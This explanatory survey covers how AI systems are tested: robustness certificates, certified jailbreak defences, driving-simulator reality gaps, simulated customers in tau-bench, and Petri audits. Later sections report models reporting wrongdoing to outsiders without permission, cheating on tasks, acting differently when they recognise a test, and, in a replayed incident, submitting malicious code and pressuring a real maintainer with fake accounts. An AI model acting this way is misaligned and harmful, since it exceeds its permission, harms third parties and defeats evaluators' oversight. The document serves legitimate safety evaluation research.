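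Earlier methods tried to prove that no action would change, which is stricter than necessary. In the game Pong, for example, a wrong move does little harm while the ball is moving away from the player. Kumar and colleagues certified the total reward instead, so they did not have to rule out such errors. In Pong and in the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the reward they guaranteed against any attack within the budget was higher than the reward undefended policies earned under a practical attack.

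Other researchers have since refined these guarantees. *CROP* (2021) certifies both individual actions and total reward, but one of its two guarantees for total reward doesn't hold against an attacker who adapts. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average reward directly, whereas Kumar's method has to divide the reward into thresholds and certify each one.

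An average can hide occasional disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a measure that falls when rewards vary. For small β it is approximately

average reward + (β/2) × variance,

with a negative β for someone who dislikes risk. A policy with an average reward of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 scores about 98 when β = −0.01. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed scores, especially against larger attacks, but too much caution eventually lowered the guarantee.

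All these certificates concern changes to what the policy observes. They do not cover an opponent that acts within the rules, like the program that beat KataGo without tampering with its input. They also hold only for the environment in which the researchers measured the rewards, usually a simulator.

### Guarantees for large language models

GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the largest language model for which Zhang and colleagues report results on a complete output. They tried to prove that small changes to the numbers representing each token would not change the model's most likely next token. They succeeded for 45 of 50 inputs when they compared only the 20 most likely tokens, and for 20 of 50 when they compared the whole vocabulary of about 50,000.

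The permitted changes reached only 3 to 7 per cent of the way to the nearest different token, so the certificates don't cover even one changed word. They are also weaker than strict proofs, because the calculation includes an error term that the researchers estimated from samples and then doubled for safety. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 checks on GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, which is reassuring but doesn't replace a proof. Larger models take much longer to check, and for a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, checking attention in a single layer took about 45 minutes per input.

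For current chat models, researchers have mostly tried to certify defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and returns a response that agrees with the majority of the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with the weaker assumption that the jailbreak usually stops working, with a probability that testers estimate from known attacks.

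The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on that probability. If a jailbreak has an 80 per cent chance of failing on each of ten copies, it fails on a majority of them about 97 per cent of the time. If an attacker finds wording that survives half of the random changes, that figure falls to 38 per cent. The proof does not rule out such wording, so the result is closer to a calculation about known attacks than to a guarantee against new ones.

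*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead describes a defense that hides random parts of the user's text and leaves the developer's instructions intact. This is closer to the method of hiding words and has the same limitation. It can bound the effect of changing a certain number of tokens, but that bound doesn't cover a jailbreak written from scratch, which isn't a slightly changed version of a harmless prompt.

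None of these methods proves that a current large model will give a correct reply to every paraphrase of a question, or that an agent will complete a task safely whatever its tools return. Either proof would need a precise definition of correct behaviour as well as better bounds. Developers can still prove useful properties of the ordinary code around a model. For example, they can use conventional methods to prove that the shop's refund tool rejects any payment larger than the original purchase, whatever the language model writes, though the assistant could still promise a customer too much.

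## Simulation for driving and control

A proof about a driving policy holds only to the extent that the model of the car's surroundings used in the proof is accurate. Most tests of driving policies also depend on such a model, because road trials are slow, expensive and dangerous. Developers usually test a policy on recorded drives first and then in a simulator, and the two methods can give opposite results.

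### Why recorded drives can mislead

A recorded drive is a series of camera images, each with the steering angle the human driver chose. The tester shows the images to the policy and measures how far its angles are from the driver's. Researchers call this offline or open-loop testing, because the policy's response to one image has no effect on the next image. In an online or closed-loop test, the policy steers a real or simulated car, so each action changes what the camera sees next.

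Suppose a policy steers slightly too far left on every image. The recording still shows the view from the middle of the lane, because the human driver stayed there. In a closed loop, the car would drift left, and the policy would have to steer from views that its training data may not contain.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three steering networks offline and online on the same 90 simulated scenarios. A network failed offline if its average error was 2.5 degrees or more, and failed online if the car strayed more than about a metre from the centre of its lane. They chose these limits to match, since a car 2.5 degrees off course at 30 kilometres an hour drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds.

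| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Offline and online results disagreed in about 46, 63 and 60 per cent of scenarios. Nearly all the disagreements were offline passes that failed online, as 150 of 194 did. In one scenario the network's error stayed below 1 degree on every image, but the errors added up and the car ended more than 1.5 metres from the centre. Offline failures predicted the online result much more reliably, since 74 of 76 also failed online.

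These disagreement rates probably don't apply to better policies, because the three networks failed at least 80 per cent of the online tests. A test that rejected everything would have matched the online results more often than the offline test did. A stricter offline limit would also have caught more failures. However, Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which offline testing would be enough, and their best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71 per cent of the time.

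### Better scores for recorded data

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes other weaknesses of testing on recorded drives. A policy is penalised for choosing a different but equally safe manoeuvre, and the other road users can't react to what it does. If the policy brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording.

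Newer policies plan a path for the next few seconds, and testers have often scored them by the distance between that path and the human driver's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this distance with closed-loop driving scores for seven planners. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score. If smaller distances perfectly predicted higher scores, the rank correlation between the two would be −1. Wang and colleagues report −0.36, although the figures in their table give about −0.14. With seven planners, neither value differs reliably from zero.

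A policy can also score well on the distance measure by continuing the car's current motion. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small network given only the car's speed and acceleration, with no information about the road ahead, matched the best results on a popular set of recorded drives.

The NAVSIM benchmark still uses recorded drives, but it checks the planned path for safety:

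score = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 2 × C + 5 × EP) / 12.

NC is zero if the path causes a collision, and DAC is zero if it leaves the drivable area. If either is zero, so is the whole score. The other terms measure the time left before a possible collision, comfort, and progress along the route. A safe, comfortable path with a progress score of 0.6 gets (5 + 2 + 3) / 12, or 0.83.

This score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving scores across eight planners. SafeDrive was one exception, ranking third on recorded data but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to its caution, because the simulator benchmark can penalise slow driving. But the version they used scores speed separately, and the two planners that moved ahead of SafeDrive in closed loop had made less progress than SafeDrive on the recorded data. The cause is therefore unclear, and eight planners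 are too few to show how common such exceptions are.

### A simulated test, step by step

A closed-loop test in a simulator runs like this:

1. The tester defines a scenario: the map, the weather, the car's starting point and destination, and what other road users will do. For example, a van might stand half in the lane while another car approaches.
2. The simulator draws what the car's camera would see and calculates any other sensor readings.
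3. The policy responds with steering, throttle and brake commands.
4. The simulator moves the car according to a model of its physics, and moves the other road users, who may react to it.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times a second until the car arrives, crashes or runs out of time.
6. A program checks the trajectory against safety rules, such as no collisions and no running of red lights.

Researchers most often use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found CARLA in 45 of them, compared with 16 for each of the next two platforms. Fuzzers automate the search for scenarios that make the policy crash.

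Many CARLA benchmarks use a driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60 and running a red light by 0.70. A car that does both but finishes its route scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

A driving policy can score well overall and still behave dangerously. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) tested driving policies at gaps of different widths, some too narrow to pass. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score, 71.8, but never stopped at a blocked gap. It also passed cleanly in only 21 of 40 runs where passing was possible.

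Benchmarks can also overstate a policy's ability by testing it on the same kinds of scenario it trained on. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) pairs familiar CARLA routes with versions that differ in only one way, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned policies fell by an average of 22.8 per cent on the changed routes. When a wall blocked the road, usually with a picture of a road printed on it, the four strongest policies all failed. A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data succeeded on 95.3 per cent of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were possible to complete.

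### From software to the road

Developers add real parts to a test in stages:

| Level | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | Nothing | A model of the driving logic, the car and its surroundings |
| Software in the loop | The driving software | The car, its sensors and its surroundings |
| Hardware in the loop | The software and some hardware, such as the car's computer | The rest of the car and its surroundings |
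| Vehicle in the loop | The whole car, on a test bench or an empty track | Traffic, and often all the sensor readings |
| Mixed reality | The car and its sensors | Obstacles or traffic inserted into the sensor readings |
| Proving ground | The car and staged events | Usually nothing |
| Public road | Everything | Nothing |

Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that two tests with the same label can simulate different parts, so a report should list which parts were real.

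Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies in six countries. Almost all said they used several of these levels, depending on what they needed to find out, and sometimes returned to an earlier one when the software changed. Software tests can run huge numbers of scenarios, but they don't reveal hardware faults or delays. One engineer reported that a model can behave differently after developers compress it to run on the car's own computer. The researchers recruited seven of the nine practitioners through existing contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry.

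### Four ways to test a small car

In driving, the reality gap has three parts. The perception gap is the difference between simulated and real sensor readings. The actuation gap is the difference in how the simulated and real cars respond to the same commands. Together they cause the behaviour gap, where the policy drives differently in simulation than on the road. Tests miss real failures when the simulator is too easy, and report false ones when it poses unrealistic problems.

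The size of the gap between simulated and real results depends on the policy as well as the simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of real video that needed similar steering, and tested Autumn, Komanda and Chauffeur on the same images. A policy's average errors on the simulated and real images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in about 96 per cent of pairs for Autumn and Komanda, but in only 66 per cent for Chauffeur.

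*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four levels of testing on a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor. The car had to stay on an indoor track and avoid two obstacles. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car so that a simulator could place a digital copy of it in the same position.

They tested two driving systems. One was a neural network that turned camera images directly into driving commands, trained on 50 laps of real driving. The other was a modular system that used the depth sensor to detect obstacles and then planned a path around them. These are the numbers of failed runs, where a failure means leaving the track or hitting an obstacle:

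| System and test | Software only | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Real car and obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, hard layout | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy layout | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard layout | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
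| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The software-only runs and the real ones failed on different tests, although their totals were fairly similar, with 5 failures in 29 software-only runs and 7 in 29 real ones. All five software-only failures came from one test, which the real car always passed, and the software-only version always passed the tests that produced the seven real failures.

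The simulated car moved differently from the real one. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled 30 per cent further, and the radius of its left turns was little more than half that of the real car's. Using the real car removed these errors, but the network still failed all five runs on the hard layout because it was receiving simulated images. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images of obstacles scored 0.21 against real ones, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93.

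The researchers confirmed why the modular system had failed by giving its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs both in software and on the real track, so its failures had come from detecting obstacles too late or in the wrong place. The simulator's unrealistically clean depth readings had hidden this problem.

Mixed reality matched the real car in every row, but it had a large advantage because the car saw the real room and only the obstacles were virtual. The samples were also small. Four failures in eight runs are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent, so the matching results on the hard layout are weaker evidence than they seem. Lambertenghi and colleagues say that their simple tracks and a simulator that was not fully photorealistic may have made the gap larger than it would be with industrial tools.

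### When the same test gives different verdicts

Driving simulators often produce different results when the same test is repeated, even when their random numbers are fixed. *Beyond Infraction Scores* ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same settings and got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine produced different results.

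Driving tests can therefore be flaky, as some tests of language models are. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that a third of its driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found a rate of only 1 to 5 per cent, depending on how it defined a failure. The rate therefore varies greatly with the simulator, the scenarios and the definition of failure.

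Some of the variation comes from the simulator, for example from its physics calculations, its image rendering, or the order in which parallel processes finish. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also describes systems under test that make random choices. Fixing the simulator's random numbers does not control those choices.

Repeated runs let a tester estimate how often a policy fails. As with language models, a single run can easily miss an occasional failure, and comparing two versions of a policy takes many runs. A tester needs about 290 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the crash rate from 20 to 30 per cent.

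Repeating runs is particularly important after an automated search, because a search that keeps the worst results from thousands of single runs will keep some that were just bad luck. Reruns take a lot of time, so Amini, Naseri and Nejati tried using machine learning to identify flaky tests with fewer reruns (*Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2023). Inconsistent results are a worse problem with real cars. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed described critical failures that appeared only occasionally and that nobody could reproduce, and they knew of no general solution.

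Repeating a simulation can't correct an error that is present in every run. If the simulated road has too much grip, all thousand runs of a test will give a stopping distance that is too short. Running the test in a second simulator may expose such an error. In one example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), the same lane-keeping model failed on the same road in two simulators and passed in a third. The different results show that at least one simulator is misleading, but only a comparison with a real car can show which.

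### Checking a simulator against the road

A passed simulation shows that one version of a policy kept to the tester's rules in the scenarios tried, in that simulator. To use the result as evidence about real driving, the developer has to compare the simulator with a real car:

1. Record the commands sent to a real car, replay them in the simulator, and compare speed, turning radius and stopping distance.
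2. Put the same objects in front of real and simulated sensors, and compare what the car's software detects.
3. Run matched scenarios on a test track and in the simulator, and compare the paths and the verdicts.

The developer should not use the same recordings to adjust the simulator and to check it, or the check will be too favourable.

As with language-model judges, the final comparison needs more than an overall rate of agreement. Suppose a developer runs 100 matched scenarios in simulation and on a track. The car passes 80 in both, fails 8 in both, fails 8 only in simulation and fails 4 only on the track. The verdicts agree 88 per cent of the time, but the simulator misses 4 of the 12 real failures. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of disagreement separately, because missing a real failure is usually more serious than investigating a false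 alarm.

Of the 235 studies in the review, 179 proposed ways to reduce the gap, but only 61 reported results from more than one of four areas: sensor readings, driving behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. A more realistic image is useful for testing only if it changes how the car drives, which researchers can't determine by measuring images alone.

How closely a simulator has to match reality depends on what the developer wants to test. The practitioners in Song and colleagues' interviews considered some simulators good enough to test how a car plans its route around traffic, but not whether it recognises a pedestrian in poor light. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, accepts some simulated results after checking the model and verifying it with physical tests. According to the review, Euro NCAP's procedure allows idealised perception, so a good simulated result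 isn't evidence that the car's cameras work well.

Guidelines from UNECE, the United Nations body that develops international vehicle rules, recommend that developers compare virtual tests with physical ones and justify any conclusion about conditions the comparison didn't cover. Developers have to repeat the affected comparisons after they retrain the policy or update the simulator, because a new policy may respond to details in the simulated images that the old one ignored.

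## Simulated users, tools and workplaces for language-model agents

A recorded conversation has the same weakness as a recorded drive, because it can't show how a customer would have responded to a different reply from the shop's assistant. Testers therefore simulate the customer and the shop:

| Part of the test | Driving policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Map, weather and route | A customer's goal, the shop's records and its rules |
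| Reactions to the agent | Simulated road users | A language model playing the customer |
| Effects of its actions | A physics model moves the car | Tools, played by code or by another model, change the records |
| Verdict | Traffic and safety rules | A check of the final records, or a judge that reads the conversation |

### A return in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for an online shop and an airline. The shop's database contains 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent can reach it only through 15 tools written in ordinary code. The agent also receives the shop's policy. GPT-4 plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see.

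In one of the 115 shop tasks, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is in debt, sad and very brief. A successful run goes like this:

1. The model playing Davis makes both requests together.
2. The agent looks up her order and the prices. Davis sees its messages but not its use of the tools.
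3. The agent applies a rule in the policy: customers can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so she can't do both.
4. It tells her that the return is worth 54.04 and the exchange would save 41.64.
5. She chooses the return, and the agent records it.
6. The model playing Davis ends the conversation. A program then compares the database with the only correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two amounts.

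The score is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. Like the final-state check in *ReliabilityBench*, this score ignores the wording and order of the conversation, but it works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. To find ambiguous instructions, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and examined the ones that rarely or never succeeded. The scoring is also unsound in Barr's sense, because an agent that records the return without asking Davis to confirm it breaks the policy and still scores 1.

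A shop needs an assistant that succeeds every time, so Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^4 is 70 / 210, or 33 per cent. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61 per cent of single runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25 per cent. If every task had the same 61 per cent chance of success, pass^8 would be about 2 per cent. The model must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

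Newer benchmarks extend this design. In τ²-bench, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes, the customer can also use tools, as when a support agent talks someone through fixing a device. *T1-Bench* (2026) simulates conversations that span several kinds of service.

### Tools played by a language model

A tool simulated in code gives the same answer to the same request every time, but somebody has to write the code for each tool. A language model can instead invent plausible results, including for requests no programmer foresaw. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys both approaches and describes a simulator of either kind as a function that takes the current state and the agent's action and returns a text description of the next state.

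In one study, trained models predicted the next state correctly about 99 per cent of the time in structured text environments. At that rate, if errors are independent, about 40 per cent of 50-step runs contain at least one error. For example, a simulated shop database might confirm a refund at step 10 and have no record of it at step 30. The agent could then fail because of the simulator's error, or conclude that the shop isn't real.

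### Real people in place of simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much simulated customers differ from people. They recruited 451 adults to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three separate groups covering the full set. They then ran the same tasks with 31 language models as the customer. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

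They compared communication style, the amount of information in each message, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. These are some of the differences:

| Behaviour | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% of messages | GPT-4o: 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | GPT-4o: 49.0% |
| Order numbers and similar details | 2.6 per message | UserLM-8B: 4.8 |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o: 14.6%; UserLM-8B: 3.0% |
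| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o: 19.1% |

A simulated customer often supplies a full name, email address and order number, whereas a real one might open with a first name and a vague request for help. When things went wrong, real customers complained, while simulated ones tended to suggest politely that the agent try something else.

For each behaviour, Zhou and colleagues scored the similarity between a simulator's rate M and the human rate H as

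100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H).

GPT-4o's politeness, for example, scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The overall index averages the four behavioural scores with two others, which measure how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the agent match those from people. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

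The agent completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that polite, forgiving and well-informed customers put the agent in an "easy mode". This is plausible, but they did not vary one trait at a time to see which ones matter. The human participants were also acting out somebody else's request. If they forgot a detail, the run would fail the strict database check, which could explain part of the gap.

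A simulated user can sound unlike a person and still give roughly the right success rate. GPT-4o scored 31.5 for communication style, but across tasks grouped by difficulty, its success rates differed from the human ones by an average of 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. Of the models in the main comparison, GPT-5.1 reacted to errors most like a person, but its success rates were off by 17.2 points. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt describing the human habits made some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour more realistic but lowered its overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

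The study also raises doubts about the database check. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that scored 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33 per cent of those that scored 1. Some of these disagreements are probably errors by the participants, who couldn't inspect the database and might not notice a return recorded against the wrong item. Others arise because the check gives no credit for a different but acceptable solution. Replacing the participants' ratings with a model's would not help much. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the scale, though it slightly underrated task success.

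### Training simulators on real conversations

Developers train chat models to be helpful, which prepares them poorly to play an impatient customer. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, Naous and colleagues trained a model called UserLM on 384,000 existing human conversations with the roles reversed, so that it learned to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's.

UserLM-8B was one of four specialised simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested, all trained to imitate users or human behaviour. The four scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. Small size doesn't fully explain these scores, because Qwen2.5-7B, a general model about the size of UserLM-8B, scored 69.5. UserLM-8B reacted to errors more like a person than most general models did, but it sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

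The agent succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators struggling to follow the task instructions, not to greater realism, so a lower success rate does not prove that a simulator is better. They suggest training simulators on a separate set of human conversations and checking the result with different users and tasks. Until that works, they recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, repeating a smaller set of tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking of agents stays the same. Their participants came mostly from one English-speaking US population, so a check with similar participants would not represent every shop's customers.

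### Audits in which a model writes the scenario

τ-bench needs a person to write every task. Automated auditors, like those that searched for planted flaws, can instead invent the scenario and play everyone and everything in it except the model under test, known as the target. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, works this way. One set of audits examined whether agents would report wrongdoing to outsiders without permission:

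1. A researcher describes the behaviour to look for in a short text, called a seed instruction.
2. The auditor invents a company, writes the target's instructions and defines tools such as email.
3. It gives the target a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hides evidence of wrongdoing deep among the files.
4. Whenever the target uses a tool, the auditor writes the result. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something different.
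5. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 0 to 1 on qualities such as deception.
6. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts.

Targets were much more likely to report the wrongdoing when their instructions allowed them to act independently. Some also tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that the targets were partly following the pattern of a familiar story. An invented scenario can encourage this because its hidden documents are put there for the target to find. Anthropic (2026) also cites a real case of misconduct, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, who had rejected its code.

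Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seed instructions on every target, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. The scores can rank models tested on the same seeds, but they don't estimate how often a model misbehaves in use. Anthropic notes that the absolute values depend on how many seeds could provoke a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary. They may also depend on the context given to the auditor, which *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) finds can change what the auditor draws out of a target.

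### When the model recognises the test

A language model's reasoning sometimes includes a remark that the situation looks like a test, and the model may then behave more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A driving policy may respond to artificial-looking images, but it doesn't reason about why somebody is showing them to it.

A model that recognises a simulation can look better or worse in the test than it really is. It may hold back because it recognises that its conduct is being tested, or it may take a harmful action because it concludes that its tools are fake and nobody would get hurt.

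Some clues that an agent is being tested can't be removed without removing the test itself, such as the agent's unusual authority and access to secret documents. Others are avoidable, such as a simulated customer who writes unnaturally or a tool that returns contradictory results. The computer that runs the test can also reveal that it is a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put an open-source agent in an isolated environment and took steps to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

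Developers now publish measurements of models' awareness of being tested in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model mentioned being tested about 30 per cent more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in automated audits. Anthropic attributed the rise mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a lower limit on awareness. Failure First's analysis of the same card lists unspoken awareness at about 29 per cent.

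### Estimating how much awareness matters

The simplest approach is to compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 6 of 100 audits and mentions a test in 40 others. Its rate of misbehaviour in the 60 audits where it doesn't mention a test is 10 per cent. This may differ from its rate in real use, because the two groups contain different scenarios. In the Mythos Preview audits, clear cases of test awareness appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios.

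A better experiment makes the same scenario more realistic and checks whether behaviour changes. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a classifier that sent implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, the changes reduced Claude models' spoken awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3 per cent, so a rate of 40 per cent would fall to about 21. Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most targets. Several models took less initiative, apparently because they missed temptations that now appeared later, among mundane material. A drop in misbehaviour can therefore mean that the test no longer works because models don't notice the temptation.

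Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. This raised the realism win rate, a measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real ones, from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The share of runs in which the target cheated on its task did not change significantly. Either realism had little effect on cheating, or the audits were still too artificial for an effect to appear.

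Testers can also start from real sessions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) takes the beginning of a real session and lets an auditor continue it. These audits had a realism win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the sessions they came from. In 900 audits, no target stated outright that it was in a test, though a few transcripts were unclear. Of these methods, this one matches real use most closely, but it can't rule out that a target recognized the test without stating so. It also works best for situations similar to those users have already brought to the model.

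### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

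The model had described the people it targeted as "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a week after discovering the incident, AISI was still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. If that belief caused the attack, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet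 access. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the exercise.

| Information added to the summary | Mythos 5 when asked | Mythos 5 when continuing the task |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 pieces | Began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope | Kept attacking |
| 16 pieces | Usually said so | Attacked in every run |
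| 16 pieces and an explicit instruction not to attack | Not reported | Attacked in 3 of 25 runs |

With only 25 runs, the true rate in the last row could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 per cent. Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also attacked frequently in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. Just three models showed a clear mismatch between answers and actions when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

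Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Every argument that the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, but they had no access to the training details.

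The replays make it unlikely that the July attack happened only because the model lacked evidence that its target was real. They don't establish what the model believed. The replays were themselves simulations, and in one transcript the model reasons about contradictions in the edited summary. Developers also usually state the limits of a task in their instructions, which may influence the model more than a summary does. Every replay started from the same run, at a point where the model was about to attack, so the results can't show how often it would reach that point.

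### One hundred new scenarios

To see whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues used Petri to create 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not attacking | Stated that tool results were fake |
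|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope | Under 10% |
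| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mainly cited obstacles that might be absent elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is hard to interpret because the model usually treated its tools as fake and might act differently on a real network. Its attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way. The 60 per cent for Mythos 5 does not predict how often it would attack in ordinary use, since every scenario put the model under pressure after earlier failures.

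The researchers also measured how often models suspected that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in 2 per cent of runs, but when asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct in 45 per cent. The true level during the task may lie between the two, because the question itself prompts the model to look for a hidden purpose. Newer Anthropic models raised the possibility much more often and attacked much less.

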